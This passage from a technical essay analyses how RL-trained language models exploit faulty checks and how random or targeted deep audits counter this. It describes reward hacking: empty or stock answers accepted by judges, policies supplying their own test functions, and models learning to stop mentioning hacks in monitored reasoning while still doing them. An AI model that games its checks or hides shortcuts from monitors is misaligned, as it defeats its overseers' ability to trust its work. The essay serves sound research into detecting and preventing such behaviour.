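In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) derive this condition for a check that never rejects a right answer. They also prove that the training record alone is not enough to tell whether the condition holds.

Egashira and colleagues tried to remedy this by switching to the undamaged check at regular intervals. When they used it for just one update in ten, a run that would otherwise have plateaued was only delayed. The "python" run needed it for every second update to avoid collapse. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger, because a correct answer containing the trigger passed both checks.

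### Faults that nobody planted

Policies often find the faults that real checks have, as well as planted ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which an LLM judge wrongly rewarded stock openings, and 94% of the policy's outputs became only the phrase "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted, and this behavior became established within about 170 updates.

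In one logic task, the policy sees labelled examples and has to state a rule that explains them, but the check tests only whether the rule gives the right labels. Trained policies often listed the labels one by one instead of stating a rule, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. True performance stalled after about 250 updates while the reward kept rising.

Policies don't always learn to exploit the errors a check misses. Some of the unit tests for MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, accept wrong programs. A policy trained on them got more reward than it deserved, but the share of undeserved reward did not grow over 800 updates, and its accuracy on other problems did not fall. In another study, researchers gave judges eight hidden biases. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 updates, and never exploited the other two. They took longer to find biases that had little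 connection to the task. When eight models could overwrite the tests that scored them, only two learned to do it without first seeing examples of such behavior.

So training finds the pattern only if the policy sometimes produces the rewarded feature on its own and the feature earns more reward than what the policy would otherwise do. Length, layout and tone easily meet this condition, since models vary all three from one answer to the next. More capable policies can produce a wider range of outputs, so they will probably come across more of a check's faults than the models in these experiments did. The number of faults may also grow, because an AI judge can become less accurate as the policy's outputs change.

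### Do people miss more errors after training?

In all these experiments the check was a program or a model, but Wen and colleagues studied human raters. After RLHF, the share of wrong answers that their time-limited raters accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on questions about long stories (the QuALITY test set) and by 18.3 points on programs (the APPS test set). The models got no better at the tasks.

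This result appears to match what the argument for decorrelation predicts. The reward came from stand-ins for a human rater, and training on it produced errors that real people also missed. However, three other researchers later inspected the published code, reran part of the experiment, and concluded that much of the effect probably came from an unrealistic setup.

The problem arose because the software cut each story off after 482 tokens during training, about a tenth of the average length. The three researchers had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that 88.6% of the shortened stories in the training set, and 86.4% in the validation set, no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The policy therefore usually had no way to determine the right answer. The reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument,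 but none of the story, so it couldn't check whether the policy's answer was right. When the researchers reran this set-up, the policy learned to pick the same letter about 98% of the time and argue for it.

They then repaired it by giving both models the full story, which meant replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model that can read much longer texts. They also had the policy reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. With these changes, accuracy rose above 70%, compared with about 50% in the original, which is the rate for guessing between two answers. It isn't entirely clear which change mattered. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy dropped back to near chance. However, the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return.

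The repair covers only the story questions with a general-purpose reward model. They did not retrain with the reward model built for the story task, or on the programming problems, where they found milder faults of the same sort. There, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and the 384-token limit on programs may have favoured dense code that people find hard to read. They also did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how many of the repaired model's wrong answers people would accept.

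Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They argued that a person with only a few minutes cannot check a long story either, so a reward model that doesn't see the story imitates such a person fairly well. They added that popular training software commonly cuts texts short, even if leading laboratories have the resources to avoid it. They still regard the policy's effect on human raters as unintended because they neither instructed nor trained it to deceive anyone, though they accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

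Both sides have a point. A reward that can't depend on the truth is worth studying, especially since people who had the story in front of them were misled by arguments shaped by a reward model that had no access to it. But it is an extreme case, so the 24.1 points don't estimate how ordinary RLHF affects raters. The repaired run suggests that a policy will often learn to answer correctly if it has the information and the check can recognize a correct answer. The programming result has had less scrutiny but may hold up better, because requiring code to pass two easy tests is a realistic weak check.

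### Scoring a model on its written reasoning

Google has measured a related effect in the reasoning that current models usually write out before they answer. A developer can read this reasoning to see, among other things, whether a model is knowingly taking a shortcut. Google examined an existing training run to estimate what happens when training puts pressure on this reasoning as well as on the answer, and published the results in October 2026.

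Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports figures from a small run that did not feed into any production model. During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, so the model appeared to be discussing far fewer shortcuts. But features of the solutions that usually indicate reward hacking became 26% more frequent, and the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

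A rough calculation shows how misleading the vocabulary was. Suppose the number of hacks grew by the same 26%, and that 89 of every 100 hacks at the start were openly discussed and 11 were silent. Those 100 hacks would become 126, with about 80 discussed and 46 silent. Openly discussed hacks would have fallen by only a tenth, while silent ones would have roughly quadrupled.

Presumably, mentioning the shortcut could lower the score, and the model could stop mentioning it but keep using it. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the scoring process, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This supports Google's view that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change. This is only one comparison of two runs, but it comes from a developer's own training rather than from a fault that researchers designed to be found.

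### Would unpredictable misses do less harm?

The arithmetic experiment gives the most direct support. One check accepted a random half of all wrong answers, and another accepted only the wrong answers containing "python". The random check let through far more errors at the start, but training with it lowered the model's score by a few points, while training with the "python" check destroyed the model's ability to add.

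Egashira and colleagues also tested a check that accepted wrong answers containing the trigger only some of the time. When it accepted 80% of them, "python" no longer caused a complete collapse. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, began to recover after about 100 updates and ended below normal. At 50%, neither model exploited the word, and training was only slightly slower than with a sound check. Results for "Certainly" and for numbers that were merely close to the right answer also improved as the check accepted these errors less consistently.

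Comparing expected rewards explains part of this. Suppose answers with the trigger are nearly always wrong and the check accepts them with probability p, while an honest attempt succeeds with probability s. Using the trigger then brings more reward on average when p is greater than s. At p = 0.8, the trigger has the advantage at the start of training, when s is about 0.2, but loses it if s rises to 0.9. That fits Qwen's fall and recovery. At p = 0.5, the trigger should still have had the advantage at first, but honest accuracy presumably passed 50% before the trigger could spread.

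Other experiments with random mistakes mostly gave similar results, with some large exceptions. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, and 75.9% with none reversed, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. The effect also depends on how the mistakes are distributed. Reversing all the verdicts in up to 15% of answer groups did little harm, while reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. In another study, random reversals lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model, although part of that loss may have occurred because the study didn't use the usual cap on each update.

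Benchmark results may overstate how well training tolerates noisy rewards. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and some of these models improve under almost any reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. This may be partly because it had seen the test before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The arithmetic experiment avoids this problem because its sums were new.

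The experiments support replacing regular misses with random ones when the total stays about the same, but not accepting many more misses to make them random. They also suggest that a regular pattern is most dangerous when the policy solves few problems honestly. By the break-even calculation, using a trigger that the check catches 70% of the time lowers the expected reward of a policy that solves 90% of the problems honestly, but raises it for a policy that solves 10%. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar result for policies that could tamper with their own check, which succeeded most readily when honest reward was scarce.

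## Random deep audits

The mistakes of a first check come from what raters and tests fail to look at, so a developer can't simply turn regular misses into random ones. Random deep audits leave the first check as it is and add a slower, better check on a sample of the outputs it accepts:

1. Every output goes through the first check. A rejected output earns 0.
2. A random number generator selects each accepted output for a deep audit with probability p, the audit rate. Nothing about the output affects the draw.
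3. An accepted output earns 1 if it escapes the draw or survives the audit. If the audit finds an error, the output earns −L instead, where L is the size of the penalty.

A pharmacist might spend 20 minutes on each of a randomly chosen tenth of the accepted discharge summaries, comparing every item with the letter. Summary A's tidy medication table wouldn't lower its chance of being audited, and the pharmacist would look up the dose regardless.

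### How a rare penalty changes the reward

Assume for now that the audit catches every error it examines. If the first check misses an error with probability m, the error earns 1 with probability m(1 − p), earns −L with probability mp, and otherwise earns 0. Its average reward is therefore

m(1 − p) − mpL = m(1 − p(1 + L))

The first check misses type A errors 10% of the time and type B errors 80% of the time, so the gap between their average rewards is 0.7(1 − p(1 + L)). If the developer audits one accepted output in ten (p = 0.1) and a caught error earns the same as an ordinary rejection (L = 0), the gap only shrinks from 0.70 to 0.63, and training still shifts towards type B at 90% of the original speed. This fits the arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues, in which a sound check on one update in ten only delayed a plateau. If L = 9, the gap is zero and both types of error earn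 nothing on average.

The gap closes when p(1 + L) = 1, so the break-even audit rate is 1/(1 + L). That is 50% for a penalty of 1, 10% for a penalty of 9 and 1% for a penalty of 99. Above this rate, the errors that the first check misses most often earn the least. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) derives a more general condition for AI systems that must justify their proposals. The probability of detection times the sum of the gain and the loss must at least equal the gain, after adjusting for any difference in effort.

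The audits hardly change how often each type of error is caught. At an audit rate of 10%, the two checks together catch 91% of type A errors and 28% of type B errors, compared with 90% and 20% without the audits. The penalty offsets this gap in the rewards, so training no longer favors type B errors, but most of them still go undetected.

### Penalties count only when the policy receives them

This arithmetic resembles the economics of crime. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from Gary Becker's 1968 model, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offense against the chance and severity of punishment. But the paper uses "incentivized" to mean only that the training signal makes a behavior more probable, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. A penalty affects a model only when a penalized output appears in its training data,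 whereas a taxpayer may become more honest after reading about somebody else's fine.

The number of errors that auditors actually catch therefore matters as well as the average. Suppose that each update contains 20 accepted type B errors. At an audit rate of 10%, auditors catch two of them on average. At 1%, they catch none in about four updates out of five, so those updates reward all 20 errors in full, and then an occasional update contains a reward of −99. At the break-even penalty, the standard deviation of an accepted error's reward is

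√((1 − p)/p)

which is 1 at an audit rate of 50%, 3 at 10% and about 10 at 1%. The average is zero in each case, but training needs many more updates for that average to take effect when audits are rare. A kind of error that occurs only a few times in a run may never meet an audit at all.

A different problem arises if the auditor is itself a model that earns rewards for catching errors and loses some reward for each audit. As errors become rarer, it gains less from auditing. In the model that Agarwal and colleagues analyze, the equilibrium audit rate is the policy's extra gain from erring divided by the difference between its reward for a good answer and its reward for a caught error. Doubling that difference halves the audit rate, while the equilibrium error rate depends only on what the auditor gains from catching errors and loses by auditing. Heavier penalties for caught errors therefore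 reduce auditing without reducing errors. This equilibrium is generally unstable, so real training may not settle there. Random audits avoid the problem because the developer sets the audit rate.

### Inverse-propensity correction

The penalty of 9 at an audit rate of 10% comes from *inverse-propensity weighting*, a standard method in survey statistics. It divides each observation by the probability of making it, so that the sample also represents what wasn't checked. If an accountant checks a random tenth of a company's receipts and finds $40 of overcharging, a natural estimate for all the receipts is $40 divided by 0.1, or $400.

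The same reasoning works for rewards. A full audit would lower the reward of an accepted error from 1 to 0, a change of −1. If auditors see only a tenth of accepted outputs, each error they catch gets ten times that change, for a reward of 1 − 10 = −9. In general, if a pass earns a and a full audit would give a caught error c, then

corrected reward = a + (c − a)/p

Averaged over the random draw of audits, an accepted error receives a reward of c, as it would under a full audit. Statisticians call such a correction *unbiased*. It requires the developer to know each accepted output's audit probability, which must be above zero. Because the correction is unbiased only on average, the rewards in any one batch may still differ greatly from those of a full audit.

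### Why training records cannot replace audits

Moya and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to infer the missed errors from data that training already produces, such as rewards, token probabilities and gradients, although doing so would take less work than auditing.

The proof compares two possible worlds in which the first check accepts the same outputs, but the accepted outputs that are correct in one world are errors in the other. For example, a check that ignores doses accepts a summary whether it gives 2.5 mg or 5 mg. The right dose is 2.5 mg in one world and 5 mg in the other. Because the check returns the same rewards in both worlds, training the same starting model with the same random draws produces the same outputs, updates and log. A program that uses only this log must give the same verdict on the 5 mg summary in both worlds, so its verdict is wrong in one of them.

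The argument also shows that no fix is guaranteed to work. An update that makes 5 mg summaries rarer removes errors if 5 mg is wrong, but correct answers if it is right. A penalty for drifting from the starting model cannot show which dose is right, and neither can a longer log.

A monitor may still do well in practice. If a developer knows that a summary must agree with the letter and has some way to compare the two, the developer can rule out one of the worlds, and the proof no longer applies. But the developer then has information about correctness that the first check didn't provide, and an audit provides such information one output at a time.

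### Steering away from audited errors

Moya and colleagues also designed a way to use audits that leaves the rewards alone and adds a correction to each parameter update:

1. Estimate the direction g in which a change of parameters raises the acceptance rate fastest.
2. From the errors that auditors caught, each weighted by 1/p, estimate the direction h that raises the probability of accepted errors fastest.
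3. Remove the part of h that lies along g, and move the parameters in the opposite direction to what remains.

The remaining direction is h − ((g·h)/(g·g))g, where · is the dot product. A small enough step against it leaves the acceptance rate unchanged. If the first check never rejects a correct answer, every accepted output is either correct or a missed error, so any probability the correction takes from missed errors must go to correct answers.

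The experiment tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model. The task was to replace each of six digits with a two-digit code and write out the resulting 12 digits, but the first check covered only the last two digits. Every prompt included a hint that had the correct last two digits but a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward. Before reinforcement learning, 30.5% of the answers were correct and 39.1% were missed errors.

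After 20 rounds of GRPO without audits, the check accepted 99.4% of answers to new problems, but only 2.2% were correct. When auditors examined a random quarter of the accepted answers and the researchers applied the projected correction, 95.2% of answers were correct. This took an average of 72 audits per run. With every accepted answer audited, 97.2% of answers were correct.

The projection in step 3 was optional. Moving directly against h gave 96.1% at the same audit rate and 98.4% with full auditing. But projection sped up learning. After five rounds with full auditing, 85.0% of answers were correct with projection, compared with 65.6% without it.

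These results probably make low audit rates look more effective than they would usually be. The researchers made every nonzero correction at least as large as the ordinary update, so rarer audits made the correction noisier but not weaker. A fixed penalty, by contrast, has less effect on average as audits become rarer. The policy could also do the task from the start, and there was one obvious way to cheat, which a few dozen audits could identify.

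### Random audits fail where targeted audits succeed

In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University and Virginia Tech tested a design closer to the simple one, with a fixed penalty and ordinary GRPO. They trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode programming problems. Their first check had a serious flaw. If an answer supplied its own test function, the grader ran that function instead of the real tests. They call a program a hack if it passes in this way but fails the real tests, which served as the deep audit.

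Every run began with a model that produced hacks in 24% of its answers and lasted 40 updates. Each update used 16 problems, with 16 answers per problem. The audit budget was a third of the accepted answers. The table gives the range over three runs for each design, except the one without audits, which had a single run.

| Accepted answers audited | Hacks in the last ten updates | Audits per run |
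|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 0 |
| Random single answers | 46–56% | about 2,650 |
| All accepted answers in random groups | 36–52% | about 2,600 |
| All accepted answers in the groups with fewest passes | 0–0.2% | about 1,350 |

Targeting needed about half as many audits because the budget was a share of the accepted answers, and fewer answers were accepted as hacks disappeared. The researchers repeated part of the comparison with Qwen2.5-3B on arithmetic puzzles that the model could pass by changing the target number. In one run each, the hack rate ended at 50% with random groups and 0.08% with targeted groups.

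Targeting works because GRPO scores answers against their siblings. In a group of K answers, of which k pass and the rest fail, each pass has an advantage of

√((K − 1)(K − k)/(K × k))

With 16 answers, the advantage is 3.75 for a single passing answer, 0.97 for each of eight and 0.25 for each of fifteen. (Li and colleagues divide by K − 1 when calculating the standard deviation, whereas the discharge-letter example divides by K.) An undetected hack on a problem that the policy otherwise fails can therefore get fifteen times the boost it would get as one of fifteen passes. Early in training, 55% to 63% of the audits targeted at these groups caught a hack, compared with 44% to 46% of the audits of random groups.

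### The reflected penalty

In these runs, a caught hack earned less than an ordinary failure. If a pass earns *a* and a failure earns *b*, a caught hack earns the **reflected penalty**, 2*b* − *a*, which is as far below *b* as *a* is above it. On LeetCode, *a* was 3.5 and *b* was 0.5, so a caught hack earned −2.5.

Suppose a group has four hacks and twelve failures. If the audit gives the hacks the same reward as a failure, all 16 answers score the same and the policy learns nothing from catching the hacks. The reflected penalty instead gives each answer the negative of the advantage it would have had without the audit. In one pair of runs, the researchers audited the eight groups with the fewest passes at each update. The hack rate ended at 46% with the ordinary failure reward and 0.04% with the reflected penalty.

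Even auditing every accepted answer didn't reliably eliminate hacks with the ordinary failure reward. Three such runs ended with 1.4%, 8.4% and 21.1% hacks, whereas three with the reflected penalty ended with none. One likely reason is that some programs supplied their own test function but were also correct, so they still received full reward, which reinforced the behavior.

Targeting gives up some of the protection of randomness, because the number of passes in a group now predicts whether it will be audited. In the runs with the ordinary failure reward, the share of hacks in groups with at least 12 passes rose from about half to over 80%, and targeted audits then found no more hacks than random ones. With the reflected penalty, hacking collapsed before it spread to those groups, but nobody has tested whether that holds over a run much longer than 40 updates. Auditing every group with some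 minimum probability would be a sensible precaution. Li and colleagues tried a 10% minimum in one puzzle run, and only 0.3% of the answers in its last ten updates were hacks.

### What group scoring does to the break-even rate

On a scale where a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the reflected penalty is L = 1, so the simple formula gives a break-even audit rate of 50%. An accepted hack still earned an average reward of 0.34 with the 33% budget in the LeetCode experiment and 0.44 with the 28% budget in the puzzle experiment. Both budgets were below the break-even rate, so the failure of random audits in these experiments is consistent with the formula.

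The formula predicts results less well when penalties are heavier. Li and colleagues also tried a reward of −11.5 for caught hacks (L = 4) at an audit rate of 40%, which should have given accepted hacks an average reward of −1. Auditing random groups did not suppress hacking in either of two runs. Auditing random single answers suppressed it in one run, but in the other, hacking rose again to 13.7%.

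The four discharge summaries illustrate this. A and B pass the first check, C and D fail, and without an audit A's advantage is +1.00. The table shows what happens at different penalties if an audit catches A. The last two columns compare the audit rate at which A's advantage averages zero with the rate from the simple formula.

| Reward for caught A | Advantage of A | Advantage of B | Advantage of C and D | Break-even rate in this group | Simple formula |
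|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 63% | 100% |
| −1 | −1.41 | +1.41 | 0 | 41% | 50% |
| −9 | −1.72 | +0.74 | +0.49 | 37% | 10% |
| −99 | −1.73 | +0.59 | +0.57 | 37% | 1% |

GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in the group, and a huge penalty also widens that spread, so raising L from 9 to 99 changes almost nothing for A. In this group, no penalty can bring the break-even rate below about 37%. For a lone hack among failures, the break-even rate is 50% for any penalty above zero, because the hack's advantage is the same size whether it is positive or negative.

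Heavy penalties also lead training to make the summary that breaks off halfway and the one with no diagnosis more likely, because both look good next to a reward of −9. The only good summary, B, gets a smaller boost than it would with a mild penalty. A developer who wants to rely on rare audits and large penalties therefore needs a training method that doesn't rescale each group's rewards in this way.

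### Small budgets and noisy corrections

On LeetCode, even targeted audits with the reflected penalty failed when limited to 10% of accepted answers, leaving hack rates of 40% and 45% in two runs. With a limit of 20%, the rate fell below 0.3% in both runs. A heavier penalty at the 10% limit lowered the rate to about 2%, but it later rose to 10%, and to 45% when the researchers continued the run.

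Correcting the advantages instead of the rewards worked better. In a method Li and colleagues take from Sakib and colleagues, the developer computes a group's advantages before and after the audit, divides the change by the probability of the audit, and adds the result to the original advantages. The correction comes after the rescaling, so the rescaling cannot shrink it. At a 10% budget, the method reduced hacks to 0.8%, although in only one run.

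In the puzzle experiment, two such corrections, both unbiased, reduced hacking to about 2% or less with 28% of accepted answers audited. One applied inverse-propensity weights to the rewards without dividing by the standard deviation, and the other corrected the advantages. But the resulting models had solve rates on new puzzles 6 to 12 percentage points lower than models trained with targeted audits and the reflected penalty.

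An unbiased correction gives the same rewards as a full audit on average, so the loss could have come from those rewards or from the noise in estimating them. Li and colleagues therefore also trained models with full audits, and these came within about two points of the models trained with targeted audits. In one run, concentrating the corrected audits on groups with few passes also recovered most of the loss. The full audit's rewards were evidently not the problem. The researchers attribute the loss to the correction's randomness and the way it spread audits over groups, but they haven't separated the two effects.

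The projected correction from Moya and colleagues did badly in this setting. The original version ruined the policy in a single update when training changed all the model's parameters, so Li and colleagues adapted it. The adapted version ended with 65% hacks, compared with 15% for the same correction without the projection. Ordinary training was still rewarding hacks, and the projection removes any part of the correction that directly opposes the reward. The projected correction's success on the digit task may therefore depend on details of that experiment.

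A developer can estimate before a full training run whether an audit plan will suppress hacking. Li and colleagues collected answers to about 1,000 prompts from the starting checkpoint, applied an audit plan to them, and added up the advantages that went to hacks. If the total was negative, they predicted that training would suppress hacking. The prediction was right for 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 they had predicted in advance. The method needs reliable verdicts on the accepted answers in the test set, which are easy to get when a program does the deep audit but expensive when a pharmacist does it.

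### Errors that the audit also misses

So far the audit has caught every error it examined. If it catches a given kind of error only with probability v, the average reward becomes

m(1 − pv(1 + L))

When v is 0.5, the developer can compensate by doubling the audit rate. The main objection to relying on random audits is that when v is zero, the reward for the error stays at m whatever the penalty, even if the developer audits every output.

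Suppose the hospital changed the apixaban dose after sending the discharge letter. A summary that copies the letter correctly now gives the wrong dose. The rater and the pharmacist who spends 20 minutes comparing the summary with the letter both miss the error, because they assume the letter is correct.

Such errors may be rare at first, but once the others are removed, they are the only errors that still earn reward. Suppose 1% of errors are invisible to the audit and get past the first check 80% of the time, while the penalty holds the average reward for every other kind at zero. With the exponential update and a step size of 0.5, each round multiplies the ratio of invisible to other errors by e^0.4, or about 1.49. After 12 rounds, invisible errors make up just over half of all remaining errors. Meanwhile, the audits find fewer errors, which looks like success. Li and colleagues accept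 that a strong check with blind spots would push a policy towards errors in those blind spots, though their experiments didn't test this.

The two-worlds argument also applies here if we treat the first check and the audit as a single check. No record of their verdicts can guarantee that a developer will find errors that pass both. Random audits can therefore correct for a poor first check only as far as the auditors can recognize its mistakes.

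Auditors may also reject good work. If an audit rejects a correct output with probability f, the output's average reward falls to 1 − pf(1 + L), which is 1 − f at the break-even rate. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, had maintainers of software projects review patches for a benchmark of real repairs. The maintainers accepted 68% of the reference patches, which the benchmark treats as correct. Some rejections may have been about style or project standards instead of errors. But if f were 32%, a correct output would earn 0.68 on average, less than the 0.8 for an error that auditors cannot detect.

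### How far independent auditors help

If auditors made mistakes independently, adding more of them would quickly shrink the blind spots. Three auditors who each miss 20% of errors would all miss the same error only 0.8% of the time. Current models fall far short of this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared three leading judges from different companies: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each was right on 91% to 93% of a set of answer pairs, but they made mistakes together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.56. For n judges with average error correlation ρ, the researchers estimate the equivalent number of independent judges as

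n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which gives 1.4 for these three.

Using judges from different companies did little to make their errors more independent. Errors were about as correlated between leading judges from different providers as between three of Google's Gemini models. The nine judges in Gupta and Joshi's survey came from seven model families but were worth only about two independent judges, and according to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), no way of weighting them could raise that number to three. Combining strong and weak models increased independence but not accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues added five smaller open-weight judges to six leading ones, the equivalent number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading judges from different companies.

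A second reviewer finds some new problems. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the same model shared 52.2% of all the defects they found, compared with 37% to 46% for reviews by different models. A different model is therefore the better second reviewer, but these figures don't account for defects that both reviewers missed.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that averaging several verdicts reduces mistakes peculiar to one judge but cannot by itself rank errors that every judge endorses. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) reports that a single check's mistakes tend to cluster among the answers to one prompt. Adding more judges doesn't remove that dependence.

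An auditor with different evidence seems more useful than another auditor who reads the same documents. In the apixaban example, a clerk with access to the current prescription would find the error immediately, while ten more pharmacists with the old letter would not. For the same reason, running a program seems better than asking another model to read it. None of these studies tested this kind of independence in training.

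### What deep audits cost

A model can now do some deep reviews for a few cents. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude models in November 2026 on reviewing software patches that looked plausible but were sometimes wrong. The 270 reviews by the Opus model cost $23.30, or about 9 cents each. Reviews by the smaller Sonnet and Haiku models cost about 3 cents and half a cent each. These figures exclude the cost of the computers that the reviews ran on.

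Suppose the first check accepts half of the 512,000 answers in the earlier training run example. Model reviews of all 256,000 accepted answers, at 9 cents each, would cost about $23,000, so sampling would have little financial benefit. Clinician reviews of a random tenth of them, at the price in that example, would cost about $850,000 and take 8,500 hours. Clinician reviews of half the accepted answers, the break-even rate for L = 1, would cost over $4 million.

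Recent published prices for expert verification are scarce. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) estimates that a person needs about three hours to do one of its web-research tasks, which costs $45 at $15 an hour. An expert who only checks the result may need less time but would charge more per hour. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that an expert's fee also covers responsibility for the outcome, which can make an audit expensive even if the reading is quick. It concludes that sampling is unavoidable because the supply of experts cannot grow as fast as AI output.

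Developers can combine model and expert auditors. For *VADE* (2026), a project that builds test tasks from professional documents, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra reviewed 50 finance tasks that experts had also reviewed. Both models found all five problems that the experts had found, but also flagged other tasks where human review didn't confirm a problem. The paper recommends using models as a first screen and having an expert check what they flag. That would save expert time, but the comparison cannot reveal problems that the models and the experts all missed. Developers who use this approach should still send experts a random sample of unflagged outputs.

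Neither training experiment dealt with these costs. The models had between 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have. The deep audits were programs that gave cheap, reliable verdicts almost at once. Human audits would also slow training down. Li and colleagues completed 40 updates in about two hours, or one every three minutes, so the verdict from a 20-minute audit would arrive about seven updates too late. In RLHF, a developer could instead use the audits to correct the reward model's training data, but neither experiment tried that.

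## Spot-checks divided by domain and difficulty

Uniform random audits sample each domain only in proportion to its size. Suppose a developer has 10,000 accepted outputs and can audit 200 of them. If specialist advice on subjects such as medicine and tax law makes up 5% of the outputs, it gets about ten audits. If four of those ten outputs are wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere between 12% and 74%. A narrower subject that makes up 0.5% of the outputs, such as blood thinners, gets one audit on average, and more than a third of the time it gets none.

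With *stratified sampling*, the developer decides in advance how many answers to check from each domain and difficulty level. *Sampling Techniques* (Cochran, 1977), a standard textbook, describes the method. The analyst divides the population into non-overlapping groups of known size, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. To estimate the overall error rate, the analyst weights each stratum's error rate by its share of the population, so checking many answers from a small stratum doesn't distort the estimate.

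One of Cochran's reasons for stratifying is to get estimates of known precision for particular parts of a population. Estimating the error rate for specialist advice to within about 10 percentage points takes about 90 audits of that advice. A uniform sample would need about 1,800 audits in total to include that many.

Stratifying can also improve the overall estimate. Cochran's example uses a sample of 24 cities to estimate the total population of 64 American cities in 1930, which was 19.6 million. A simple random sample gives a standard error (the typical size of the error) of 2.4 million. Dividing the cities into two strata, the 16 largest and the other 48, and sampling each in proportion to its number of cities lowers the standard error to 1.4 million. Taking 12 cities from each stratum lowers it to 1.0 million, because the large cities differ from one another in population much more than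 the small ones do.

### The best division for estimating the overall error rate

The *Neyman rule*, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, tells the analyst how to divide the checks. In the version that allows for costs, which Cochran proves and SAS's *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure* implements in software, the number of checks in stratum h is proportional to

W_h × S_h / √c_h

where W_h is the stratum's share of all outputs, S_h is the standard deviation within it and c_h is the cost of one check. If each check finds an output either right or wrong, and a share q of the accepted outputs is wrong, then S = √(q(1 − q)). This is largest when half the outputs are wrong.

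The square root comes from balancing the time a check takes against the variance it removes. With n checks, a stratum adds about W²S²/n to the variance of the overall estimate, so one more check removes about W²S²/n². The division is best when an extra minute of checking would remove the same amount of variance in every stratum, and solving that condition for n gives the rule.

The table applies it to an invented mix of outputs.

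| Stratum | Share of accepted outputs | Share that is wrong | Standard deviation | Minutes per check | Share of checks | Share of checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 80% | 2% | 0.14 | 10 | 76% | 34% |
| Code | 15% | 20% | 0.40 | 40 | 20% | 36% |
| Specialist advice | 5% | 40% | 0.49 | 160 | 4% | 30% |

Specialist advice contains 30% of all the missed errors but gets only 4% of the checks, slightly less than its share of the outputs, because checking it takes so long. If every check took the same time, the rule would give specialist advice 12% of them. But one specialist check takes as long as 16 chat checks, which together are more useful for measuring the overall error rate.

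For the same total time, this division gives an estimate with about 20% less variance than a simple random sample. Giving each stratum its proportional share already achieves a 16% reduction, so adjusting the shares further adds little. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates similarly small gains for studies in which a judge scores every item and people review some of them. Sending more reviews to the stratum where the judge predicts people's ratings poorly saves up to 12.9% of the reviews if the judge is much worse there than elsewhere, but barely 2% if the difference is moderate.

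A developer can therefore depart some way from the optimum without losing much precision. *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, a paper published by Statistics Canada on compromises between proportional and Neyman allocation, proves that there is a flat region around the best compromise. In the example above, spending 50% of the checking time on specialist advice instead of 30% would provide two-thirds more checks of that advice and increase the standard error of the overall estimate by only 8%.

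### Removing the reward for errors in each domain

Training can still reward errors in a particular domain even when spot-checks measure the overall error rate accurately. Preventing this requires a high enough audit rate for every combination of domain and difficulty, because penalizing wrong code does little to offset the reward for a wrong drug dose.

With a penalty of 9 for a caught error, the break-even audit rate is 10%. For 10,000 accepted outputs, auditing 10% of each stratum means 800 checks of chat, 150 of code and 50 of specialist advice, which take about 367 hours. If the developer divided those hours by the Neyman rule, auditors would check 9.3% of chat, 13.3% of code and 8.2% of specialist advice. The average reward for an accepted error would then be 0.07 in chat, −0.33 in code and 0.18 in specialist advice, so it would be highest in the domain with the highest error rate.

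Hard domains may need a higher audit rate than the common one, because auditors probably miss more errors there. If specialists catch only half of the errors they examine, the audit rate for specialist advice has to double to 20%, and the total rises to 500 hours. A heavier penalty in that stratum could replace the extra audits, but GRPO's rescaling would weaken the penalty.

Even at a sufficient audit rate, spot-checks may catch few errors in a small domain. In the earlier example of a training run, each update produces 512 answers, and the first check accepts about half. With the mix in the table, about five of the accepted answers would be wrong specialist advice, so auditing 10% of them would catch one roughly every two updates.

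### Letting a judge's confidence divide the checks

The Neyman rule requires error rates that the developer doesn't know before checking. The developer can adjust the division as verdicts arrive, as *TS-Neyman* (2026) does with an algorithm that works for strata such as domains, subgroups or levels of confidence. Alternatively, the developer can use an automated judge's scores both to form the strata and to predict how much the verdicts in each will vary.

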